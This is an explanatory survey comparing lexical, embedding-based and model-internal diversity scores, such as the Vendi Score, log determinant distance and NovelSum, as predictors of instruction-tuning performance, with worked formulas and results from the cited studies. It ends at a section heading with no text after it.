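# Does diversity measured inside a language model predict instruction-tuning results better than lexical or external-embedding diversity?

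## What is being compared, and how a diversity score is tested

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a pretrained language model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and instruction tuning is the usual way to then teach it to do what a user asks. Many practitioners call this supervised fine-tuning. The model being tuned is the student model.

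Early work used large collections of instruction-response pairs. Zhou and colleagues then showed that 1,000 pairs picked or written by experts could beat much larger sets, according to *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023). That result made choosing data a research problem of its own. Both the quality of the responses and the range of tasks covered by the instructions seemed to matter.

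Testing every candidate dataset by fine-tuning a model on it is slow. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025), one fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, a run on the whole pool of 396,000 would have taken about 40 hours, and grading the models with GPT-4 cost around $1,000. Scoring the diversity of a 10,000-example set took ten seconds on a single GPU, once the vectors for the examples existed. If a score computed from the data alone could predict how good the tuned model will be, engineers could discard weak datasets before training on them. People already select data on the assumption that diversity helps. For instance, the method in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranks candidate examples by how informative they are, then skips any that are too similar to one already chosen. It is still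 unsettled which diversity score to trust, and in particular whether scores computed inside a language model predict results better than scores based on word counts or a separate embedding model.

### Representation and scoring formula

A diversity score depends on two choices, though a single name often covers both. The first is the representation, the vector or set of words that stands for each training example. The second is the scoring formula, which turns all the representations in a dataset into one number. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates the two in a procedure that represents the texts, compares them in pairs, and then summarises the comparisons.

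The studies of instruction tuning draw on five kinds of representation:

- the words themselves, as single tokens or as short sequences (n-grams);
- an external embedding, which is a vector from a separate model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together;
- a hidden state, the activations inside a language model as it processes the example (Yang and colleagues average the last hidden layer over at most 256 tokens);
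- a loss gradient, the direction in which the example would change a model's weights during training;
- learned features, patterns that a second network has learned to pick out of the hidden states.

Measures of model-internal diversity use a language model's hidden states, gradients or learned features. External embeddings are less distinct from these than the names suggest, because several current embedding models are language models with extra training on similarity. The main difference is this extra training, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, but similarity in meaning may not be what matters for learning.

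A model-internal diversity score can be computed in the student, meaning the model being fine-tuned, or in a separate proxy model. Yang and colleagues compute their vectors in the student, either LLaMA-3-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes gradients from a small proxy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and fine-tunes other models, such as Llama-3.2-1B. A proxy score can be reused for any student, while a student-specific score must be recomputed for each one. If a proxy score predicts results well for a student from another model family, its advantage is unlikely to come from information about that student's particular gaps.

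Researchers can combine formulas and representations quite freely, so neither "gradient diversity" nor "the Vendi Score" refers to a single score. Jung and colleagues apply the Vendi Score, defined below, to both gradients and external embeddings. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) applies pairwise distance to gradients, restricted to the small set of weights that parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts. After filtering for diversity, the root-mean-square distance between examples rose from 3.26 to 4.41 on medical data and from 1.36 to 1.55 on maths data.

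### Four formulas

The type-token ratio is the classic lexical measure. For a dataset of $N$ examples,

$$\mathrm{TTR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{unique}(x_i)|}{|x_i|},$$

where $|x_i|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in example $i$ and $|\mathrm{unique}(x_i)|$ is the number of distinct ones. "The cat saw the dog" has four distinct words out of five and a ratio of 0.8. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so Yang and colleagues sample 30 tokens from each example to take out most of the effect of length.

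In this form, the formula never compares one example with another, so it can give a dataset of duplicates a high score. When Yang and colleagues built datasets by copying one example 10,000 times, the average ratio was 0.887, slightly above the 0.870 for random samples from their full pool. Other lexical measures avoid this problem. Distinct-n, for example, divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number, so copying lowers it when the n-grams are counted across a whole set of texts.

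Average pairwise distance is the most common formula for vectors:

$$\mathrm{APD}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d_{ij},\qquad d_{ij}=1-\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $e_i$ is the vector for example $i$, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Some authors report the sum instead of the mean, which doesn't change the ranking when all datasets have the same size.

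Average pairwise distance barely reflects redundancy. If 100 distinct examples are each copied 100 times, nearly all pairs still consist of two different examples, so the average falls by only one per cent. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) advise against the measure altogether in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sequences of datasets that varied only in the number of topics, the evenness of their shares, or the distance between them, and checked whether each of 21 formulas ranked the datasets correctly. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but on Wikipedia sentences its mean correlation with the true order fell to roughly half, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score and 0.88 for the best formula.

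Facility location measures coverage of a larger pool. If $V$ is the pool and $A$ the subset chosen from it,

$$\mathrm{FL}(A)=\sum_{v\in V}\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{sim}(a,v).$$

Facility location finds the most similar chosen example $a$ for each example $v$ in the pool, then adds up those similarities. A high total means that the examples in the pool have close representatives in the subset. (If the formula uses distances instead, it takes the minimum, and a lower total means better coverage.) Adding an outlier to the subset raises average pairwise distance a lot but improves the facility location score only a little. The score also depends on the pool, so the same 10,000 examples can cover one pool well and another poorly.

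The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of species diversity in ecology, is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is computed from an $n\times n$ table $K$ of the similarity between every pair of examples, where each example has similarity 1 to itself. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. If the similarity function is valid (positive semidefinite), they are never negative and add up to 1, so each can be read as the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction. The entropy of these shares, $-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i$ (with $0\log 0=0$), is large when they are even and zero when one direction has everything. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of distinct examples, which ranges from 1 when all are identical to $n$ when every two different examples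 have similarity 0. The 100 examples copied 100 times each cannot score above 100, while 10,000 different examples could in principle reach 10,000.

Friedman and Dieng leave the similarity function to the user. They present this as a strength, which it is for a general tool, but it also means that the formula itself doesn't specify which differences count.

### Three maths problems

In an example with three school problems, problem A is about trading cards and needs addition, B is about trading cards and needs ratios, and C is about lemons and needs addition. The similarity of two problems is 1 if they match on the chosen attribute and 0 otherwise.

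The first comparison is by topic. A and B are both about cards, so every entry in their similarity table is 1. Dividing the table by 2 gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0, so the entropy is zero and the Vendi Score of {A, B} is 1. A and C have different topics, so their table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing it by 2 gives eigenvalues of ½ and ½, so the entropy is $\log 2$ and the score is 2, which makes {A, C} twice as diverse as {A, B} by topic.

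Now compare by solution method. A and C both need addition and count as identical, while A and B differ. The arithmetic is the same with the labels exchanged, and {A, B} comes out at 2 and {A, C} at 1. Swapping in another formula does not rescue the original order:

| Set | Compared by | Average pairwise distance | Facility location (pool A, B, C) | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | topic | 0 | 2 | 1 |
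| {A, C} | topic | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| {A, B} | method | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| {A, C} | method | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Changing only the representation, with the same problems and formulas, reversed which set scored as more diverse in every column. With a representation that mixes both attributes equally, so that a match on one of them counts as 0.5, both sets score about 1.75.

The example simplifies one from Jung and colleagues, who took a problem about three children's Pokémon cards and looked for its nearest neighbour in their data. In the external embedding space, the nearest neighbour was another Pokémon problem with a different chain of calculations. In gradient space, it was a problem about lemons that unfolds in much the same way as the original. They chose problems that are easy to understand and note that many groupings in gradient space are hard to interpret, so a few such pairs do not prove that gradients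 track reasoning in general. But they also built two large datasets that the Vendi Score ranked in opposite orders depending on whether it was computed from gradients or embeddings.

The choice of embedding model can also affect what a diversity score detects. When Su and colleagues replaced their usual embedding model with one trained on writing style, the diversity formulas no longer picked up differences in topic. Among embedding models designed to capture meaning, average pairwise distance ranged from weak to reasonable at detecting how many topics a dataset had and how evenly it covered them.

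Some comparisons are hard to interpret because they change both the representation and the formula. If the Vendi Score of gradients predicts results better than the type-token ratio, for example, the advantage could come from either change. A cleaner design holds the formula fixed and changes only the representation. This also works for lexical representations, because the n-gram overlap of two texts can serve as their similarity in a pairwise formula.

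### The four-step test

To find out whether a score forecasts tuning results, researchers follow a standard procedure, which Yang and colleagues set out in four steps:

1. Build many training datasets that differ in diversity, usually by drawing subsets from one pool with different selection methods.
2. Compute each diversity score on each dataset.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the same student model on each dataset and measure how well it performs on benchmarks.
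4. Correlate each diversity score with performance across the datasets.

Jung and colleagues aim for a diversity score that meets one condition. Given two datasets of comparable size and quality, the model trained on the higher-scoring dataset should perform better. This test depends heavily on size and quality being comparable. Yang and colleagues fix the size at 10,000 examples and apply no quality filter when selecting them. Jung and colleagues generate all their data with one pipeline and compare subsets of equal size. Neither approach rules out every other difference between datasets, such as response length.

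In the last step, each dataset counts as one data point. Yang and colleagues used about half a million training examples in total, but their main correlations are based on 53 datasets.

Two correlation measures dominate. Pearson's coefficient shows how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_s(m_s-\bar m)(p_s-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_s(m_s-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s(p_s-\bar p)^2}},$$

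where $m_s$ is the diversity score of dataset $s$, $p_s$ is the performance of the model trained on it, and the bars mark averages over all datasets. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is the same calculation applied to ranks: the lowest value becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and so on. Both run from −1 to 1. Four datasets with diversity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and performances of 10, 11, 12 and 40 have a perfect Spearman correlation, since the order is the same, and a Pearson correlation of only 0.81, since the last point lies far off the line.

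The opposite case, a high Pearson correlation with a much lower Spearman correlation, is more dangerous for this field. If five datasets score 0, 10, 11, 12 and 13 for diversity, and the models tuned on them score 0, 12, 10, 13 and 11, Pearson's r is 0.95 but Spearman's ρ is only 0.5. Without the worst dataset, the rank correlation is exactly zero, so the score is useless for choosing among the four datasets that anyone would actually consider. Experimenters often include very bad datasets on purpose to get a wide range of diversity. Yang and colleagues, for example, made some by duplicating examples. This is reasonable, but a high Pearson correlation may then show only that the score separates very bad datasets from the rest. Spearman's ρ is less affected, though a large group of deliberately bad datasets will raise it too.

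### Tests against a stand-in for diversity

A diversity score can also be tested without instruction tuning, which takes less compute. This kind of test uses datasets whose diversity is supposedly known and checks whether the score ranks them correctly. The usual proxy for known diversity is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a text generator picks less likely words. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, generated sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. In one of their samples at 0.25, four of the five responses shown were "It was a fire."

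Zhu and colleagues followed this design to validate DCScore, their own formula. It treats each example as a class of its own and asks how easily one could tell it apart from the rest. With $K_{ij}$ the similarity of examples $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ a constant that sharpens or blurs the differences,

$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(K_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(K_{ik}/\tau)},\qquad \mathrm{DCScore}=\sum_i P_{ii}.$$

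DCScore is also an effective number of examples, and it equals 1 when all the texts in a dataset are identical. Zhu and colleagues used two Llama 2 models to generate texts for two tasks at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, with and without examples in the prompt. Across the eight combinations of model, task and prompt type, the Spearman correlation between DCScore and temperature was between 0.978 and 0.997. The Vendi Score of embeddings did about equally well, with correlations between 0.982 and 0.996.

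Distinct-n, which counts distinct word sequences, did too, at 0.970 to 0.994. The test barely separates lexical measures from embedding measures, probably because temperature affects word choice, which distinct-n measures. Tevet and Berant anticipated this problem. They also released a human-written dataset in which word variety stays high throughout, to isolate variety of meaning, according to Stasaski and Hearst (2022) in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*.

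Judgments by people or language models can serve as the stand-in instead. DCScore's correlation with the rankings of three human evaluators ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, and with GPT-4's rankings from 0.61 to 0.91. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, count how often a metric agrees with a language model about which of two sets of sentences is more diverse. They compare only sets of equal quality, so that higher quality is not mistaken for greater diversity.

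None of these results shows how well a score predicts performance after instruction tuning. A metric may track temperature almost perfectly and still register differences that don't improve the student. Su and colleagues also point out that a metric can correlate with performance without capturing diversity, because it may pick up some other property that improves the model. Such a metric can still help someone choose training data, since a forecast is useful whatever it is based on. It becomes a problem when people build datasets to maximise the score, or apply it to data where the other property no longer varies with it.

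Some studies run both kinds of test. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, first checked their metric on documents with known topic labels, then fine-tuned models on synthetic maths problems and compared diversity with accuracy. Zhu and colleagues added a small experiment that trained text classifiers on datasets generated at three temperatures. For datasets generated without examples in the prompt, DCScore rose from 482 to 1,745 to 2,082, and accuracy from 89.1 to 89.7 to 90.4 per cent. With examples in the prompt, DCScore rose from 1,376 to 1,958 to 2,048, and accuracy from 70.1 to 73.2 to 73.4 per cent. Spearman's ρ between DCScore and accuracy is 1 within each group, but each group has only three datasets. Across all six datasets it is 0.37, because accuracy differed far more between the two prompting methods than within either one.

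## The first tests, 2023 and 2024: embedding coverage and gradient volume

Early studies focused more on using diversity to choose training data than on testing whether a diversity score could predict results. An example is Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning (QDIT), which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2023 and published in 2024. Its diversity score is facility location, computed with the external embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2. The model embeds only the instruction from each instruction-response pair.

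### Selecting for coverage

QDIT builds a training set one example at a time. Each step adds the example $a$ with the highest value of

$$f(a\mid A,\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,d(a\mid A)+\alpha\,q(a).$$

Here $A$ is the set chosen so far, $d(a\mid A)$ is how much adding $a$ would raise the set's facility location score, and $q(a)$ is a quality rating. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight on quality, from 0 (only coverage counts) to 1 (only quality counts). The quality ratings came from ChatGPT for one dataset and from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses, for the others.

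Bukharin and colleagues selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from each of five pools, fine-tuned LLaMA-1 7B on them, and compared QDIT with random selection and with selection by quality alone. They scored the tuned models' answers with a reward model and had Claude 2 compare those answers with reference models' answers. They measured worst-case performance on the tenth of test instructions with the lowest reward scores.

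QDIT raised the average reward score by 1.5 per cent and the worst-case reward score by 5.2 per cent compared with selection by quality alone. When Claude 2 compared the models with one trained on all of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples, the gains were 4.17 per cent on average and 6.26 per cent in the worst case. Results on the easiest instructions hardly changed. The QDIT paper suggests that a model trained on more varied instructions is less likely to meet an instruction it can't follow.

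The gains were uneven. In the pool that mixed three datasets, QDIT's worst-case score from Claude 2 was slightly below that of quality-only selection (0.973 against 0.989). On six academic benchmarks, QDIT had a higher average than quality-only selection in four of the five pools, but random selection beat both in the Alpaca pool.

This is decent evidence that diversity helps, since QDIT gave up a little quality to get it, but much weaker evidence that the facility location score predicts performance. Performance was usually best with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9, and dropped significantly at 0.1, where the method puts nearly all the weight on coverage. So as coverage increased, performance improved up to a point and then fell. The correlation between the score and performance across these models could be positive or negative, depending on the values of $\alpha$ included.

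The experiments also used only one representation, so they can't show whether another embedding, or a representation computed inside the student model, would have worked better. Bukharin and colleagues leave other similarity measures to future work, but they tried two other ways of combining diversity with quality: skipping examples too similar to one already chosen, and taking equal numbers from each cluster. Both did slightly worse on average and often much worse in the worst case.

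The gain may also depend on the test instructions. In every experiment, QDIT's training sets covered the test instructions better than the quality-only sets did. For a test request about making a short video, the nearest instruction in the QDIT set was about making one on nutrition, while the nearest in the quality-only set was unrelated. Coverage of the pool would presumably help less if the test instructions were very different from those in the pool.

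### The determinant as a volume

In *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024), Wang, Shen and colleagues tested a score as a predictor by running the four-step test on several published datasets instead of subsets of one pool.

Their score is based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions over subsets that make diverse subsets more likely. As *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) recounts, these first served to model fermions, a class of particles in physics. Let $L$ be a table of similarities between all pairs of examples, and $L_Y$ the part of it that concerns a subset $Y$. The probability of drawing $Y$ is proportional to the determinant of $L_Y$. For two examples that each have similarity 1 to themselves and similarity $s$ to each other,

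$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2.$$

This is 1 for unrelated examples, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9, and 0 for identical examples.

The determinant also has a geometric meaning. If each example is an arrow and the similarities are the dot products of the arrows, the determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles span a square with area 1. With a similarity of 0.9 they span a thin parallelogram with an area of about 0.44, whose square is 0.19. (Wang and colleagues call the determinant the volume itself, but squaring doesn't change any ranking.)

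The determinant is far more sensitive to redundancy than average pairwise distance or the Vendi Score. A single duplicated example makes it zero, however varied the other examples are, and near-copies reduce it sharply.

There is a technical obstacle. Arrows with $D$ coordinates can span at most $D$ dimensions, so if the similarity is a plain dot product, any dataset with more than $D$ examples has a determinant of zero. The vectors in this study had at most 4,096 coordinates, and most of the datasets had about 50,000 examples. Wang and colleagues therefore used a radial basis function kernel,

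$$K_{ij}=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2),$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for example $i$ and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. With this kernel, any set of distinct vectors has a determinant above zero. For vectors of length 1 and $\gamma=1$, identical examples have similarity 1 and examples at right angles have similarity 0.14.

### From a volume to a comparable score

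The natural score would be the logarithm of the determinant, but it depends heavily on the number of examples. Two examples with similarity 0.9 have a log determinant of −1.66. Two such pairs, with zero similarity between the pairs, have a log determinant of −3.32, although the redundancy per example is the same. In Wang and colleagues' data, this dependence on size made Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by company employees, look far more diverse than datasets with 50,000. When they compared the first 15,000 examples that a selection algorithm drew from each dataset, Dolly scored as less diverse.

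Dividing by the number of examples $N$ fixes the arithmetic, since both sets of pairs then score −0.83. Two problems remain. Multiplying every similarity by a constant $c$ shifts the result by $\log c$, which has nothing to do with the data. And even perfectly spread-out examples lose some volume as more of them share the same space, so the score needs a baseline for how much loss is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues solve both with a reference dataset of the same size. Its vectors are random points on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, which they take to be maximally diverse. If $R$ is the similarity table of the reference dataset, the log determinant distance is

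$$\mathrm{LDD}=\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{\det R}{\det L}.$$

The constant $c$ now cancels, because it affects $R$ and $L$ equally. A distance of 0 means the dataset is as diverse as the reference, and a larger distance means it is less diverse. A useful score should therefore correlate negatively with performance.

The distance is also an average over examples. Suppose that an algorithm adds examples one by one, always taking the one that keeps the determinant highest, and let $\Delta_n$ be the change in the log determinant at step $n$. Then

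$$\mathrm{LDD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\Delta_n(R)-\Delta_n(L)\big),$$

which is how far the average example falls short of what an example in the reference dataset contributes. The same algorithm selects diverse subsets for training, so the distance comes almost for free once someone has run it on the whole dataset.

Dividing by $N$ does not make datasets of very different sizes fully comparable, because a larger sample from the same source is usually more crowded. Wang and colleagues therefore cut the large datasets to 50,000 examples. Dolly and OASST2 (a crowdsourced set of conversations) were already smaller.

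### Compressing the gradients

Wang and colleagues used the loss gradient as their main representation of each example, computed from the probability the model assigns to the response given the instruction. They argued that the averaged hidden states of a language model lack semantic structure, and that encoder models such as MPNet can process only short texts. But a full gradient has one number for every model weight, or billions per example.

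They reduced it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), normally a method for cheap fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer with input $z$ computes

$$h=Wz+BAz.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$, with $r$ much smaller than either. At the start $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so the added term is zero and the model's output doesn't change. The gradient for $B$ at that moment is

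$$\nabla_B\ell=\nabla_W\ell\,A^{\top},$$

which is the full gradient multiplied by a random matrix. A random projection like this approximately preserves distances, according to a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and $r=8$ as an illustration, the gradient shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to about 33,000, and the software never has to compute the large version. Wang and colleagues then joined the results from all layers and applied a second random projection, which left 4,096 numbers per example.

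They didn't train the added matrices before taking gradients, so the vectors describe the first step that the untuned model would take on each example. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the same two kinds of compression but first trained the model briefly on 5 per cent of the data. Skipping this warm-up made their selections worse. They were looking for examples that help with one target task, though, so it is unclear whether a warm-up would also improve a diversity score.

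The gradients came from Llama-7b, the same model that Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned. In the terms used here, their score measures student-specific diversity.

### Why the gradients need normalising

The length of an example's gradient depends strongly on the length of the response. The loss is an average over the response's tokens, so the gradient is an average of token gradients, which point in different directions and partly cancel. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses tend to have shorter gradients for this reason.

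This distorts any measure based on distance. Two gradients of length 10 that differ in direction by only 10 degrees are about 1.7 apart, while two of length 1 at right angles are 1.4 apart. The first pair is more diverse by raw distance, even though its two examples would push the model in nearly the same direction. A method that favors spread-out raw gradients therefore tends to select examples with short responses. In early trials with such methods, Wang and colleagues got examples with short responses or large gradient norms (lengths). They then rescaled every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.

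They tested the effect by selecting 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and UltraChat, a more diverse set of multi-turn conversations. The diversity-based selections in the table all use the determinant, but with different representations. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer to one from davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The benchmark average covers five tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding.

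| Selection | Alpaca: win rate (%) | Alpaca: answer length (tokens) | Alpaca: benchmark average | UltraChat: win rate (%) | UltraChat: benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 90 | 21.6 | 57 | 22.6 |
| Normalised gradients | 26 | 104 | 21.7 | 58 | 23.3 |
| Raw gradients | 8 | 34 | 22.7 | 54 | 22.7 |
| Llama-7b output embeddings | 21 | 92 | 22.5 | 53 | 23.3 |
| MPNet embeddings | 20 | 88 | 22.9 | 58 | 23.3 |
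| Longest responses | 39 | 152 | 23.4 | 64 | 22.7 |
| All data | 21 | 91 | 23.0 | 64 | 22.9 |

On Alpaca, selecting data with raw gradients produced a model that gave 34-token answers and won only 8 per cent of comparisons, well below random selection. Normalising the gradients raised the win rate to 26 per cent, the best result for any representation. On the benchmark average, however, normalised gradients did worse than raw ones and no better than random selection. On UltraChat, the representations differed little.

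Selecting the longest responses beat every diversity method on win rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours longer answers when it acts as a judge, so some of the advantage of normalised gradients on Alpaca may come from slightly longer answers. I put more weight on the results of Xia and colleagues, who also found that raw gradients selected many short examples and gave markedly worse results.

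 That evidence is less exposed to a judge's taste, because their tests were question-answering and reasoning benchmarks with set answers.

### Nine datasets

The main test of log determinant distance compared whole datasets. Wang and colleagues list ten instruction-tuning datasets (FLAN, Self-Instruct, Dolly, Alpaca, GPT4-Alpaca, OASST2, Orca, UltraChat, WizardLM and ShareGPT) but report the correlation for nine. Across these nine, the gradient version of the distance had Pearson and Spearman correlations with the AlpacaEval win rate of −0.85 each. The agreement between the two coefficients suggests that one extreme dataset isn't producing the whole effect.

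Nine datasets are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual approximation, which treats the datasets as independent draws, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.43 to 0.97 for a Pearson correlation of this size (ignoring the sign), so the true relationship could be anywhere from fairly modest to close to perfect.

Wang and colleagues also computed the distance from MPNet embeddings and from Llama-7b's output embeddings, which are its averaged hidden states. They concluded that only the gradients gave a useful prediction. The comparison is close to the clean design described earlier, except that the Llama-7b embeddings used a different $\gamma$. It is also the most interesting result on model-internal diversity, because the hidden states came from the student too but didn't predict its performance. The fact that the gradients were computed in the student therefore can't alone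 explain any advantage they had.

The comparison with MPNet is harder to interpret because the MPNet vectors cover only the instructions, while the gradients also depend on the responses. Two datasets with the same instructions get the same MPNet score even if one has better responses, but their gradient scores can differ. Embedding the responses as well would have made the comparison fairer. Wang and colleagues also describe MPNet only as a masked language model, a model trained to fill in missing words. If their version lacked the extra similarity training that QDIT's version had, it was a weak stand-in for external embeddings in general.

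The datasets also came from different sources, so they differed in quality as well as diversity. Some contain responses from strong language models, others adapt older language-processing benchmarks, and others come from volunteers or real users. Wang and colleagues found that datasets were more diverse by their measure when better teacher models had generated them or when a language model had rewritten their instructions to be more complex. Better teachers presumably also write better responses, which would raise the win rate whether or not diversity matters. Answer length varied too. The model trained on the full Alpaca sample averaged 91 tokens and won 21 per cent of comparisons, while the one trained on UltraChat averaged 215 tokens and won 64 per cent. With only nine datasets, it is hard to separate these influences statistically.

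The correlation could still help someone choosing between published datasets, who may not care why one is better. It is weaker evidence about subsets of a single pool, where quality and style vary much less. In the selection experiments, which are closer to that case, the gradients improved the win rate on Alpaca but made almost no difference on UltraChat.

Later work doesn't settle the matter, partly because "LDD" now refers to two different scores. Yang and colleagues included LDD in their NovelSum experiment and found average correlations with performance of 0.68 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.60 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but they computed it from the cosine similarity of hidden states rather than from gradients. Su and colleagues define LDD in much the same way, as the log determinant of a cosine similarity table, with a tiny constant added to the diagonal to keep the determinant above zero. Their formula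 has no reference dataset and no division by $N$, and higher values mean more diversity. The 0.68 and 0.60 correlations therefore don't show how well the gradient version would have done on the same models.

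## NovelSum: twelve diversity scores on the same fine-tuned models

The nine datasets that Wang and colleagues compared came from different sources, so quality and style varied along with diversity. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing nearly all their datasets from one pool and giving each 10,000 examples. They scored every dataset with eleven formulas from earlier work and a new one, NovelSum. They then tested how well all twelve scores predicted the performance of the same fine-tuned models, which makes the study unusually useful for comparing formulas.

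### One pool, many subsets

The pool combined WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat. Yang and colleagues removed examples shorter than 256 tokens, which were often of low quality and tended to be outliers, and examples with too little English. About 396,000 of roughly 506,000 examples remained. They then built datasets in several ways:

- Random selection draws 10,000 examples from the whole pool.
- K-means selection sorts the pool into 100 or 1,000 clusters and takes equal numbers from each.
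- K-center-greedy repeatedly adds the example farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.
- Repr Filter draws at random but skips any example too close to one already chosen.
- QDIT, here without its quality term, greedily maximises facility location.
- "Farthest" takes the examples with the largest total distance to all others.
- Single-source selection draws at random from one collection: WizardLM, ShareGPT, UltraChat, Alpaca or Dolly. The last two lie outside the pool.
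- Duplication takes a small number $m$ of distinct examples and copies each $10{,}000/m$ times, with $m$ ranging from 1 to 5,000.

Most methods had three runs with LLaMA-3-8B as the student, and each single source had one. The paper counts 53 LLaMA datasets, but its correlations exclude three that come from a selection method built on NovelSum, according to a note to the full results. Of the remaining 50, 24 contain duplicates. The three QDIT runs share one dataset, because QDIT always picks the same examples, and differ only in the training seed. Qwen-2.5-7B had two runs per method and 25 datasets in all, without the Farthest sets or the sets with $m$ = 1, 10 or 2,000.

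GPT-4 judged the tuned models on two benchmarks. MT-bench has multi-turn conversations and gives a grade, while AlpacaEval again gives the win rate against davinci-003, this time adjusted for answer length. To combine them, Yang and colleagues converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all runs, and added the two:

$$P_s=z_s^{\text{MT-bench}}+z_s^{\text{AlpacaEval}}.$$

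LLaMA models trained on random sets from the pool had an average MT-bench grade of 6.18 and a win rate of 75.5 per cent, for a sum of 1.20. Models trained on one example copied 10,000 times barely worked, with a grade of 1.01 and a win rate of 0.57 per cent, for a sum of −6.36.

### The scores and their correlations

Six of the eleven existing scores are familiar from earlier sections: the type-token ratio, average pairwise distance (in a cosine and a Euclidean version), facility location, the Vendi Score and log determinant distance, which Wang and colleagues had designed for gradients. The other five are:

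- **vocd-D**, a lexical measure meant to be less sensitive to length than the type-token ratio. It takes samples of $k$ tokens, for $k$ from 10 to 50, and finds the value of $D$ for which the curve $\frac{D}{k}\big(\sqrt{1+2k/D}-1\big)$ best matches the observed ratios. A $D$ of 97, typical of the random sets, corresponds to about 88 per cent distinct tokens in a sample of 30.
- **Nearest-neighbour distance**, the average distance from each example to the closest other example in the dataset.
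- **Cluster inertia**, which sorts the dataset into 200 clusters and adds up the squared distances from each example to the centre of its cluster.
- **Radius**, the geometric mean of the standard deviations along each coordinate of the vectors.
- **Partition entropy**, which sorts the whole pool into 1,000 clusters and computes $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of the dataset that falls in cluster $k$. It is highest when the dataset is spread evenly over the clusters. With logarithms to base 2, which the reported values imply, the maximum is 9.97.

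Two of the twelve scores are lexical. The other ten all use the student's own last-layer hidden states, so differences among them come from the formula alone. The table gives the Pearson and Spearman correlations with performance for LLaMA, and the average of the two correlations for each student.

| Score | LLaMA average | Qwen average | LLaMA Pearson | LLaMA Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
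| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Radius | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Pairwise distance, Euclidean | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Vendi Score | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Pairwise distance, cosine | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
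| Log determinant distance | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.17 |

The published Vendi Scores run into the tens of millions, although an effective number of examples can't exceed 10,000 here. Dividing them by 10,000 gives sensible figures for LLaMA: about 1 for a single repeated example, 7 for ten distinct examples and 1,610 for the random sets. Apparently the similarity table wasn't divided by $n$, the number of examples. This doesn't affect the correlations, because all datasets have the same size. The scores also come from a variant that gives rare directions more weight than the entropy version defined earlier.

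### Why the existing scores fall short

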